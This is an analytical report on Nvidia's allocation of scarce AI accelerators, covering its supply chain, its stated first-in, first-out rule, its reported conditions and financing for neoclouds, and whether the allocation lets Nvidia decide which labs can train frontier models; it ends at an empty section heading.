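# Nvidia's allocation of scarce AI chips as private control over who can build frontier AI

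## What is being rationed, and what is private governance?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 its customers have often ordered more of these chips than its suppliers could make. During these shortages, Nvidia has to allocate the chips, deciding which customers receive how many and when. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, requires a great many such chips, so Nvidia's allocation may affect who gets to build the most capable AI systems and on what terms. The size of this effect is disputed.

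### What the chips do

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. To train it, engineers run text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores suited to varied tasks, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, with very fast memory beside them. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design began in video games.

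Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, gives a feel for the quantities. Its largest version has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per adjustable number per token:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The GPU that Meta used, Nvidia's H100, has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta ran up to 16,000 of them together, which cuts the time to a little over two months. Developers have since used far more compute (computing power) for their frontier models, on clusters of tens of thousands of newer GPUs and sometimes more than a hundred thousand.

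The chips have to be available together because they exchange results at every training step. Each GPU works on its own share of the data or the model, and the next step cannot begin until all of them have exchanged results, over network links fast enough to keep the chips from sitting idle. A lab that receives a tenth of its order can still start, but the same run will take ten times as long and its competitors may have moved on by then, so a late delivery can hurt almost as much as a refusal.

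### From the factory to the AI lab

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Advanced packaging then mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. So Nvidia's suppliers make the earliest choices about who is served. TSMC divides its wafers and packaging capacity among Nvidia, Apple, AMD and the designers of custom chips for cloud companies, and the memory makers divide their output among accelerators, ordinary servers and phones. By June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) named memory and packaging as the growing bottlenecks.

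Nvidia secures its place in these queues by promising money early. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. Rival chip designers cannot use the capacity Nvidia has reserved. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, argues that the company's financial strength is adding to the industry's shortages. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has made a similar concession, saying that memory is scarce largely because of the AI buildout.

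Nvidia then chooses how to divide its chips among customers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. This group includes the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, were among the five clouds that secwatch.observer lists as receiving Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has always closely monitored how the company allocates chips to its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

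Many chips then pass through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and through distributors and integrators who assemble whole systems for businesses. These companies have their own queues, so a buyer's wait can depend a good deal on which supplier it uses. One integrator told Martin that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for a project when Supermicro, which had bought stock at its own risk, could ship in about two weeks. An employee of another reseller said businesses were waiting eight to twelve months.

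The companies that own the finished machines make the last choices. A compute provider, whether hyperscaler or neocloud, decides which tenants get its GPUs. An AI lab decides how to divide its GPUs between training new models and running existing ones for paying users. Nvidia's dealings with the clouds also continue after delivery. It reported $102 billion in agreements with cloud providers and data-center leases, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*.

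### Why the seller has to choose

Suppose Nvidia can obtain 100 GPUs this quarter and its customers want 130 at the current price. It could raise the price until customers wanted only 100. The chips would then go to whoever would pay the most, and Nvidia wouldn't have to choose among customers. If it keeps the price the same, it can't fill orders for 30 of the GPUs and has to decide how to divide the supply, whether by order date, by order size, in equal proportion or by preference. A seller can have good commercial reasons not to raise the price. Customers who feel overcharged have more reason to design their own chips, and a company may be safer with many buyers than with a few very rich ones.

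GPUs are still expensive. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, so its prices are about four times the direct cost of what it sells. Those prices can still be below the level at which demand would equal supply, in which case a buyer further down the supply chain can collect the difference. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia GPUs from its data centers, may have been doing so. Until late November it asked smaller renters for $15 to $15.50 an hour per Blackwell GPU, while big customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh calls the gap a scarcity premium, though some of it is presumably an ordinary bulk discount.

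### How tight supply is now

On August 26, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. For the first time, it also gave a forecast for the whole of its next fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027, and expected growth of about 70%. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, points out that this forecast reflected what Nvidia thought it could get its suppliers to make, rather than demand. Kress said on the earnings call that customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling.

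Martin inferred the widely repeated figure of a $100 billion shortfall from the gap between those two numbers; Nvidia did not state it. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current fiscal year, so growth of 70% would bring Nvidia to nearly $700 billion and a doubling to $822 billion, a difference of a little over $120 billion. (The "$100 billion" in Gerut (2026), *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, instead measures how far the forecast exceeded analysts' expectations.) Martin's estimate covers all of Nvidia's products, including processors and networking chips, and relies on what customers say they will want. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the true gap may well be smaller.

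Later statements from the company describe much the same shortage. Revenue reached $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*. On December 1 she said that demand still exceeded supply and put the growth forecast at 75%. If customers still want to buy twice as much as the year before, the unmet demand equals a quarter of that earlier year's revenue, again more than $100 billion.

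Rental prices have begun to suggest that the shortage is easing. In late November SpaceX cut its asking price for smaller renters to between $10 and $12 an hour. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia GPU, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. Parekh also cites an index of actual rental deals in which the price of the B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, had fallen 24% since mid-October. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments across all makers would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US limits on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia may also return some supply to American customers.

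SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has the most pessimistic outlook for Nvidia. It cut its forecast of global spending on accelerators in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭* (2026). It attributed the cut to weaker demand, tighter financing and the effect of the US midterm elections on data-center construction, but did not predict a collapse in demand for compute.

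A more serious allegation is that Nvidia caused some of the scarcity itself. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's hardware had become too expensive even for major cloud providers, just as the company was about to receive an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang reportedly responded by financing smaller clouds that would buy the chips. If that is right, price was already turning away some large buyers, who were not waiting for an allocation. The claim that Nvidia deliberately manufactured a shortage is speculation, and the reported financing is hard to reconcile with it, because a company that lends customers money to buy its chips is trying to sell more of them, even if it refuses to cut the price.

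The two sets of evidence also measure different things. Rents show what existing machines earn, while Kress was describing orders for new systems, and she has an interest in investors believing that demand is strong. The clearest signs of slack are in older chips and small clusters. Even after the autumn's falls, rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, were 48% higher than in late August. The most likely reading is that Nvidia's newest systems were still scarce in early December 2026 while older capacity was getting easier to find, and that the shortage could end within the next year or two, along with any power that depends on it.

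### Rules from a private body

Private governance means that a private body sets and enforces rules that others must follow to get access to something they need. Visa and Mastercard, for example, run the networks that carry card payments between banks. A shop contracts with a bank, which contracts with the network, so the network's rules reach the shop through the bank. In December 2020 both companies stopped their cards from working on Pornhub after a newspaper column described videos of child abuse on the site. The following year Mastercard told banks that served adult sites to make sure the sites verified the age and identity of everyone shown in uploaded material. No legislature had voted on that rule, but a site that ignored it would have to give up Mastercard payments, which few online businesses could afford to do. Even people who agree with the rule can question Mastercard's authority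 to impose it.

Many AI labs rent chips from compute providers that bought them from Nvidia, so a condition that Nvidia puts on a provider can also bind the labs that rent from it. Allocation becomes governance when supply depends on the buyer's conduct, for example when a cloud company must check who its tenants are before it can get more GPUs. Serving regular customers first during a shortage is allocation but not governance, because the supplier isn't telling anyone how to behave.

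### Three claims about Nvidia's power

People who say that Nvidia "controls" AI may mean quite different things, and evidence for one often gets used to support another.

People who call Nvidia's chip allocation private governance may mean that Nvidia has market power, the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing too many customers. A gross margin near 75% on rapidly growing sales is good evidence of that, at least for now. SemiAnalysis expects competition to erode this power, and has lowered its estimate of the average price of Nvidia's upcoming Feynman chip from about $110,000 to $98,000. But a company with a great deal of market power may still be willing to sell to everyone who can pay.

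A stronger claim is that Nvidia can prevent a lab it disfavors from training a frontier model. High margins do not establish this, because the lab would also have to be unable to rent Nvidia's GPUs from any compute provider, or to get by on rival chips, for long enough to fall behind. Anthropic, for example, buys accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia. To prove exclusion, one would want to identify a developer that could not train a model because Nvidia refused or delayed its order.

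A separate claim is that Nvidia sets rules of conduct for its customers, and the evidence for it lies in contracts, customer checks and closed accounts. Nvidia could set such rules without the power to shut anyone out of AI altogether, because a cloud company will accept a condition whenever complying is less of a burden than switching suppliers or waiting longer for its next delivery. Nvidia is governing on its own account when it goes further than the law requires, but not when it turns away a buyer because export law forbids the sale, since the government wrote that rule. A glut of chips would mainly weaken Nvidia's power to exclude, because a lab it turned down could rent idle GPUs from someone else. Conditions in a cloud company's supply contract might last much longer, since that company has already filled its buildings with Nvidia's machines and will want the next generation too.

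## How does Nvidia decide who gets its chips?

Nvidia has published no full set of rules for allocating its chips. Jensen Huang has publicly described a queue in which customers who order first get their chips first, unless their buildings aren't ready. Press reports, which include details the company declines to discuss, and Nvidia's disclosures to investors suggest that it has more discretion than Huang describes.

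### From forecast to delivery

Asked on an earnings call in February 2024 how Nvidia was dividing its chips, Huang said, "We allocate fairly." He did not define "fairly", but he said the company tried to avoid allocating "unnecessarily", by which he meant sending chips to a data center that could not yet use them. He also said that cloud providers knew Nvidia's product plans and had the best information it could give them on when their chips would arrive and how many they would get. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, points out that Huang needed customers to believe him, because buyers who suspect favoritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD. By July 2025, Huang was describing allocation as little more than placing an order.

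Huang gave his fullest account in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia first works with customers to forecast what they will need, because chips and data centers take a long time to build. The customer then has to send a purchase order, a formal commitment to buy a stated quantity at a stated price. Huang said that talking makes no difference until the order arrives. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", but it may serve someone else first if the customer's data center is late or lacks a component it needs to start up. Huang presented this exception as a way to keep Nvidia's own production moving.

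Patel also asked why Nvidia doesn't sell its chips to the highest bidder. "We never do that," Huang said. He said Nvidia quotes a price and keeps to it even if demand "goes through the roof", because he wants customers to be able to depend on the company. He also disputed a well-known story from Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, who told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner begging Huang for GPUs. Huang confirmed the dinner but said that nobody begged, and that the two men "just had to place an order".

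A first-in, first-out rule still leaves Nvidia a lot to decide. Suppose it can supply 100 GPUs a quarter, and Customer A orders 150 on Monday and Customer B orders 50 on Tuesday. If Nvidia completes each order before starting the next, A receives 100 in the first quarter and B receives nothing until the second. If Nvidia fills both orders at once, in proportion to their size, A receives 75 and B receives 25 in each quarter. Both orders are complete by the end of the second quarter either way, but the second method gives B half of its chips a quarter earlier. Huang did not say which method is closer to Nvidia's practice. Some customers order years' worth of chips at a time, so Nvidia presumably has to overlap its deliveries, or one giant order could hold up every order behind it.

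Nvidia also makes some of these choices before customers order. It reserves its own supplies far in advance, based partly on customers' forecasts. If it believes a customer's forecast, it can plan supply for that customer. A customer whose forecast it doubts may have to wait a year after ordering for the next available chips.

The exception for unfinished data centers is sensible, since an idle GPU helps nobody, but it too requires judgment. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had Nvidia send X, his social media company, 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla. Tesla was to get X's later deliveries in exchange. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. Huang's exception covers that situation, but on a strict reading of his rule the chips would have gone to the next customer in line, not to another company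 that Musk controlled. No other buyer necessarily lost out, because the two companies were swapping places, but the case suggests that a powerful customer can rearrange its deliveries in ways the simple rule doesn't cover.

### The new conditions for neoclouds

In November 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had set new conditions for supplying chips to neoclouds, which Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Before Nvidia allocates any chips to a neocloud, the neocloud must provide a list of its customers and the capacity each one needs. Nvidia can also reclaim chips if the data center meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so both claims rest on a single news report. They are plausible because they fit well with what Huang has said about readiness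 since 2024, but few details are available.

Nvidia would have a good commercial reason to ask neoclouds to name their customers. An AI lab that needs 10,000 GPUs may ask three neoclouds for quotes, and each may include the lab in its own forecast. Nvidia would then count demand for 30,000 GPUs, although the lab needs only 10,000. It cannot detect this double counting from the totals, but it can if all three neoclouds have to name the lab. Nvidia has a strong reason to check because it has promised its own suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

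The lists would also help Nvidia comply with US export rules and enforce its own limit on cloud companies that rent to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these companies must earn 51% of their revenue outside China. On November 30 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States will also have to verify the identity and location of their GPUs with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence* (Faisal, 2026).

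Whatever the motive, Nvidia would learn from a customer list which labs are expanding, how fast, and with which cloud company, even when it doesn't sell to those labs itself. Some of these labs and cloud companies compete with firms in which Nvidia owns shares. The requirement may also unintentionally favor large labs over startups. A neocloud can easily name a large lab that has signed a three-year contract, but not the startups that will come next spring to rent a few hundred GPUs by the week. If Nvidia counts only named demand, the neocloud will get fewer chips to offer those startups.

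If Nvidia uses neoclouds' customer lists only to remove duplicate orders, the lists are mostly a forecasting tool, though neoclouds still have to disclose their customers to get chips. If it gives more chips to neoclouds whose tenants it likes, Nvidia is indirectly choosing among AI labs. Leaving aside customers that raise export-control problems, nobody has reported a case in which Nvidia turned down a neocloud's order because of a particular lab on its list. The reported requirement also applies only to neoclouds. If hyperscalers are exempt, a lab that doesn't want to be listed can rent from one with spare capacity.

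"Reclaim" could mean that Nvidia reassigns chips it has not yet shipped, which would put in writing the practice that Huang described in April. It could also mean taking back chips that a neocloud has received and paid for, a much stronger power that would require a contract allowing it. Faisal does not specify how late a data center has to be, whether the neocloud gets its money back, or whether it keeps its place in the queue. Reclaiming is also a weaker threat when chips are plentiful. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the weeks before December, and a neocloud with an unfinished building and falling rental rates for its chips might be glad to return them for a refund.

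The Information reported only that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, watches allocation closely. Faisal goes further than the evidence when he writes that Huang has always treated allocation as a personal decision. Huang could watch the queue closely without moving anyone up or down it, although it is fair to wonder why a queue based on order dates would need so much of his attention.

### How financing adds to Nvidia's power

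A young cloud company may need Nvidia's financial help before it can order chips. It has to lease a site with enough electricity, borrow money to buy GPUs and find tenants to rent them. Lenders hesitate until the site and tenants look secure, but tenants are reluctant to commit before the company has chips. Nvidia can help by buying shares in the company, guaranteeing its lease, giving it longer to pay, or promising to rent any capacity it fails to fill, as Nvidia did for CoreWeave in a $6.3 billion agreement in September 2025.

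The sums are now very large. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for the companies expanding its market beyond the technology giants. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, quotes Colette Kress describing Nvidia's guarantees, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) has added up Nvidia's shareholdings. These figures measure different kinds of exposure and may overlap, so they can't be added together.

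| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $32 billion | Possible purchases from neoclouds, on conditions that include Nvidia's approval | Faisal, November 2026 |
| Up to $3.5 billion | Guarantees for land, power and building shells in certain AI cloud companies' leases | Jon Peddie Research, on the quarter to July 2026 |
| Up to $105 billion | Guarantees for an Ohio data-center campus that OpenAI will lease | Jon Peddie Research, on agreements of August 2026 |
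| $101 billion | Shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips | Tunguz, August 2026 |
| More than $170 billion | Everything Nvidia has "on the line" for neoclouds, by one news outlet's count | The Information |

The $32 billion is the smaller part of this exposure but gives Nvidia the most obvious discretion. According to Faisal, the money becomes available only if the neocloud secures its financing, installs the equipment and wins Nvidia's approval. A neocloud could therefore do everything it had promised and still depend on Nvidia's decision. It also has to raise the financing before Nvidia commits, even though a firm commitment would have reassured its lenders. Kress told investors on November 17 that the company would remain "disciplined and selective in our support".

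Huang plays this role down. He told Patel that Nvidia would rather leave financing to financiers and does "as little as possible" of it. But he also said that before helping a neocloud, he looks for a business plan, expertise and passion. These are reasonable criteria for an investor, but they are much more subjective than the date on a purchase order, and a neocloud that doesn't meet them may never get far enough to place an order.

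Nvidia has a fairly clear motive to supply new cloud companies. Its sales increasingly depend on a handful of customers, some of which may cut back over time, as The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* notes. Selling to new cloud companies spreads that risk, and most of them have no chips of their own to promote.

Giving a buyer longer to pay can help it somewhat as a price cut would, so Nvidia could favor some buyers while charging everyone the same price. Tunguz found that the average time Nvidia's customers take to pay had risen from 45 to 60 days by July 2026, when they owed it $63 billion. The 60-day figure is consistent with that quarter's revenue of $96.2 billion, since $63 billion is about 65% of it, or roughly 60 days of sales in a 91-day quarter. Tunguz interprets the increase as help for buyers other than the hyperscalers. That may be right, but the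 average doesn't show which customers got more time, and a rush of deliveries late in the quarter would also raise it.

Nvidia also owns shares in the labs that compete for its chips. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which gave its other customers reason to worry. The company responded that it would "continue to make every customer a top priority", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia promises its $100 billion OpenAI deal won't impact GPU supply*, which credits Bloomberg. No company can give every customer top priority during a shortage, so the most charitable reading is that Nvidia was promising that owning part of a lab would not move that lab up the queue.

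Huang defends Nvidia by saying it doesn't pick winners. "When I invest in one of them, I invest in all of them," he told Patel, recalling that Nvidia itself began as an unpromising company among about 60 makers of 3D graphics chips. But the amounts differ. Huang put the OpenAI investment at "a $30 billion scale", while Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025. Nvidia also couldn't plausibly invest in every small lab that might one day compete with those two.

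The Ohio guarantees have a more concrete effect on competition. They help secure about 4.25 gigawatts of data-center capacity, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years, and with limited exceptions the campus may host only Nvidia equipment. OpenAI can still use other companies' chips elsewhere, and the guarantees take effect in stages, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Because this agreement is disclosed, there is much better evidence of how Nvidia uses its money than of how it decides which customers get chips first.

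### Do customers have reason to fear Nvidia?

In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that many of the buyers he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard about it, because they worried that their GPUs would start to arrive late. Ross did not name the buyers or identify an order that Nvidia had delayed, and he had an interest in making Nvidia look like a bully. He joined Nvidia at the end of 2025, when it licensed Groq's technology, so he is unlikely to add details now.

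In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that US competition officials were looking into whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought from rivals. Nvidia denies using its supply to do this. It answered that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best.

According to press reports in 2026, Amazon and Google, which both design their own accelerators, warn Huang before they announce new ones. This may be ordinary courtesy, since companies that do billions of dollars of business together often give each other notice of unwelcome news. But customers anxious about their next delivery would probably do the same. Because the warnings fit both explanations equally well, they are weak evidence for either.

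A customer doesn't need to expect an outright refusal to be afraid. Faisal cites a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. A neocloud whose 10,000 B300s arrive one quarter late loses about 2,184 hours of rent on each of them:

10,000 × 2,184 × $7.19 ≈ $157 million.

That assumes the neocloud could have rented out every chip around the clock. The real loss would be somewhat lower, but the neocloud would probably still be paying for its building and loans. Nvidia could impose such a loss without ending the relationship or putting anything in writing, and could blame a memory shortage. The customer might never learn whether that was true, so the fear is reasonable even if Nvidia has never punished anyone.

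Patel raised a different kind of favoritism with Huang. The theory is that Nvidia steers scarce chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to keep the hyperscalers, which are also building rival chips, from becoming too powerful. Huang replied, "Your premise is just wrong," and explained the queue. At first sight, sales figures give the theory some support. Hyperscalers bought $49 billion of the $89 billion in data-center products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That was only 13% more than in the previous quarter, while Tunguz puts the growth among all other customers at 25%.

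The pattern did not last into the October quarter, when hyperscalers' spending rose by roughly 23% and everyone else's by about 19%. The earlier gap might not have reflected Nvidia's preferences, because high prices may already have been putting off some large cloud companies. Revenue figures don't show whether a hyperscaler ordered fewer chips or received fewer than it ordered.

The first deliveries of the Vera Rubin system are also hard to interpret. The published list of recipients included Google, whose accelerators are among the strongest competitors to Nvidia's, but not Amazon, which also makes its own chips. If Nvidia left Amazon out as punishment for competing with it, it is unclear why it included Google. Amazon may have ordered later or needed more time to adapt its data centers.

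### Telling favoritism from logistics

Records of individual orders could show much more about how Nvidia allocates its chips than revenue figures and anecdotes, which can't settle the question. For each order, an investigator would want the date and size of the purchase order, the product, the delivery date Nvidia promised, the date the data center was ready, and the date the chips arrived. The investigator could then compare customers that ordered the same product at about the same time and were ready at about the same time. If customers that also bought AMD's chips regularly waited longer, or those in which Nvidia owned shares regularly waited less, a simple queue would not explain the difference.

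Changes over time would be even more revealing. Suppose two neoclouds each order 8,000 GPUs in January for delivery in June, and in March one of them announces a large purchase from AMD. If its delivery then slips to September while the other's stays in June, that is suspicious, though a missing part could also explain the delay. Twenty such cases, with no similar delays among customers who bought only from Nvidia, would be hard to explain by chance. Nvidia's internal messages would also help, particularly any that showed who approved a change to the queue and the reason they gave at the time. The emails about Tesla's H100s show that such messages exist.

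An investigator who compares only customers with finished data centers can miss Nvidia's influence, because Nvidia may have helped some customers get ready. Suppose Nvidia guarantees one neocloud's lease and declines to guarantee another's. The first gets its loan, finishes its building and receives its chips while the second is still looking for a lender. Delivery records would show that Nvidia followed its first-in, first-out rule, but Nvidia had largely determined the outcome when it chose which lease to guarantee. A proper comparison would start with the neoclouds that asked for Nvidia's help, including those that never placed an order.

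## Does Nvidia's allocation determine who can train frontier models?

Even if delivery records showed that Nvidia favors some customers, a lab it disfavored might get compute another way. Nvidia's choice determines whether a developer can train a frontier model only if the developer needs more chips than it has, can't use another company's design, can't rent suitable chips, and can't wait. If any of these conditions fails, the developer may pay more or finish later, but Nvidia hasn't prevented it from training the model.

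All four are matters of degree. A lab with a year to spare and enough good engineers can usually move its work to a different chip, and it can nearly always rent chips at some price. Nvidia's power over a lab depends on how long the lab would take to get around a refusal and how far it would fall behind in the meantime.

### What a late delivery costs

Consider a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about 26 times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs, each rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (close to a Blackwell GPU's speed in 16-bit arithmetic), and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run takes:

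10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 11.1 million seconds ≈ 129 days.

With 50,000 GPUs it takes about 257 days, so losing half the order costs the lab a little over four months.

That assumes the missing chips never arrive. If Nvidia delivers them late, the lab can start with what it has and speed up when the rest come. With half its chips, the lab works at half speed, so the run finishes late by half as long as the chips were delayed. If 50,000 GPUs arrive three months late, the run finishes about 46 days late. The lab could also keep its deadline and settle for a smaller run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 50,000 GPUs can do in 129 days.

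How much a delay matters depends on how fast competitors are growing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it grows by about half in 129 days, so a training run that would have been among the world's largest on its planned finishing date may be of ordinary size by the time it ends. Revenue can grow even faster. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A competitor that released its model four months late that spring would have missed much of that growth and the money it would have brought in to bid for more chips.

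A delay does less harm when rivals face it too. If a memory shortage makes Nvidia ship to everyone a quarter late, no lab loses its place. Late chips also do no harm if the data center that will house them is even later. And a large lab can protect an important run by postponing other work. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), noted that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But postponing experiments to finish one model on time will probably set back the next one.

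### Who has the compute

To compare chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. Google's seventh-generation TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's own accelerator) counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so it gives only a rough idea of what a cluster can do. The 100,000 GPUs in the example come to roughly 230,000 H100 equivalents.

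In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped chips equivalent to 2.96 million H100s, about 65.5% of the total from five large chip designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google's TPUs made up about 22%, AMD and Amazon had about 5% each, and Huawei had 3%. Nvidia therefore did not control who received about a third of the new compute. Most developers couldn't simply order those chips either, because Google and Amazon use many of their own chips or rent them to a few large customers.

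Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

The labs often own very little compute. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much the five largest developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The ranges are 90% intervals, and some are so wide that the order of the top two is uncertain.

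| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | Main chips | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google TPUs | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia, some AMD | Meta |
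| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia | SpaceX |

The example run would have used about an eighth of OpenAI's fleet and more than a third of SpaceXAI's. In principle, then, each of the five could have done it without another delivery from Nvidia, if enough of its chips were on one fast network and it was willing to serve fewer customers for four months.

That makes the labs look more secure than they are, because their plans depend on rapid growth. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. A lab that plans to do so again has only half the compute it expects to use in six months, and a quarter of what it expects to use in a year. Every frontier lab needs new chips. A lab's existing chips give it time to find new ones elsewhere, perhaps enough time for one more generation of models.

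### Google and Anthropic

Google depends on Nvidia least. At the end of 2025 it owned TPUs worth 3.73 million H100 equivalents and Nvidia GPUs worth 1.23 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of Google's chips were running, which would put nearly 2.6 million H100 equivalents of TPUs in service. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was using about 1.6 million H100 equivalents across all chip types. If Nvidia had refused to sell Google another chip, DeepMind could have kept training frontier models. Google's cloud business would have suffered more, since some of its customers presumably want Nvidia GPUs.

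Anthropic owns few chips but trains and runs its models on several chip designs. Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of the chips it used in late 2025, measured by electrical power. An Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That campus is twice the size of the cluster in the example, and Nvidia had no part in allocating its chips.

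Anthropic plans to rely even more heavily on Google's chips. Parekh counts roughly $400 billion of commitments and possible spending linked to TPUs in the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The true figure may be lower, since the prospectus doesn't specify how much of the money for Google's cloud will go to TPUs.

Anthropic still wants Nvidia's chips, but it has gained access to many of them without waiting for an allocation from Nvidia. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that belonged to its competitor xAI and held GPUs Nvidia had sold to xAI. The deal covered about 300,000 H100 equivalents there, plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*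 (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, covered up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

Anthropic's independence from Nvidia leaves it reliant on cloud providers. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it rents. It also can't easily leave them, because it owes minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic has begun leasing data centers through other partners to reduce this reliance. For now, a decision by Google or Amazon to keep more chips for itself could hurt Anthropic at least as much as a decision by Nvidia.

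### OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI

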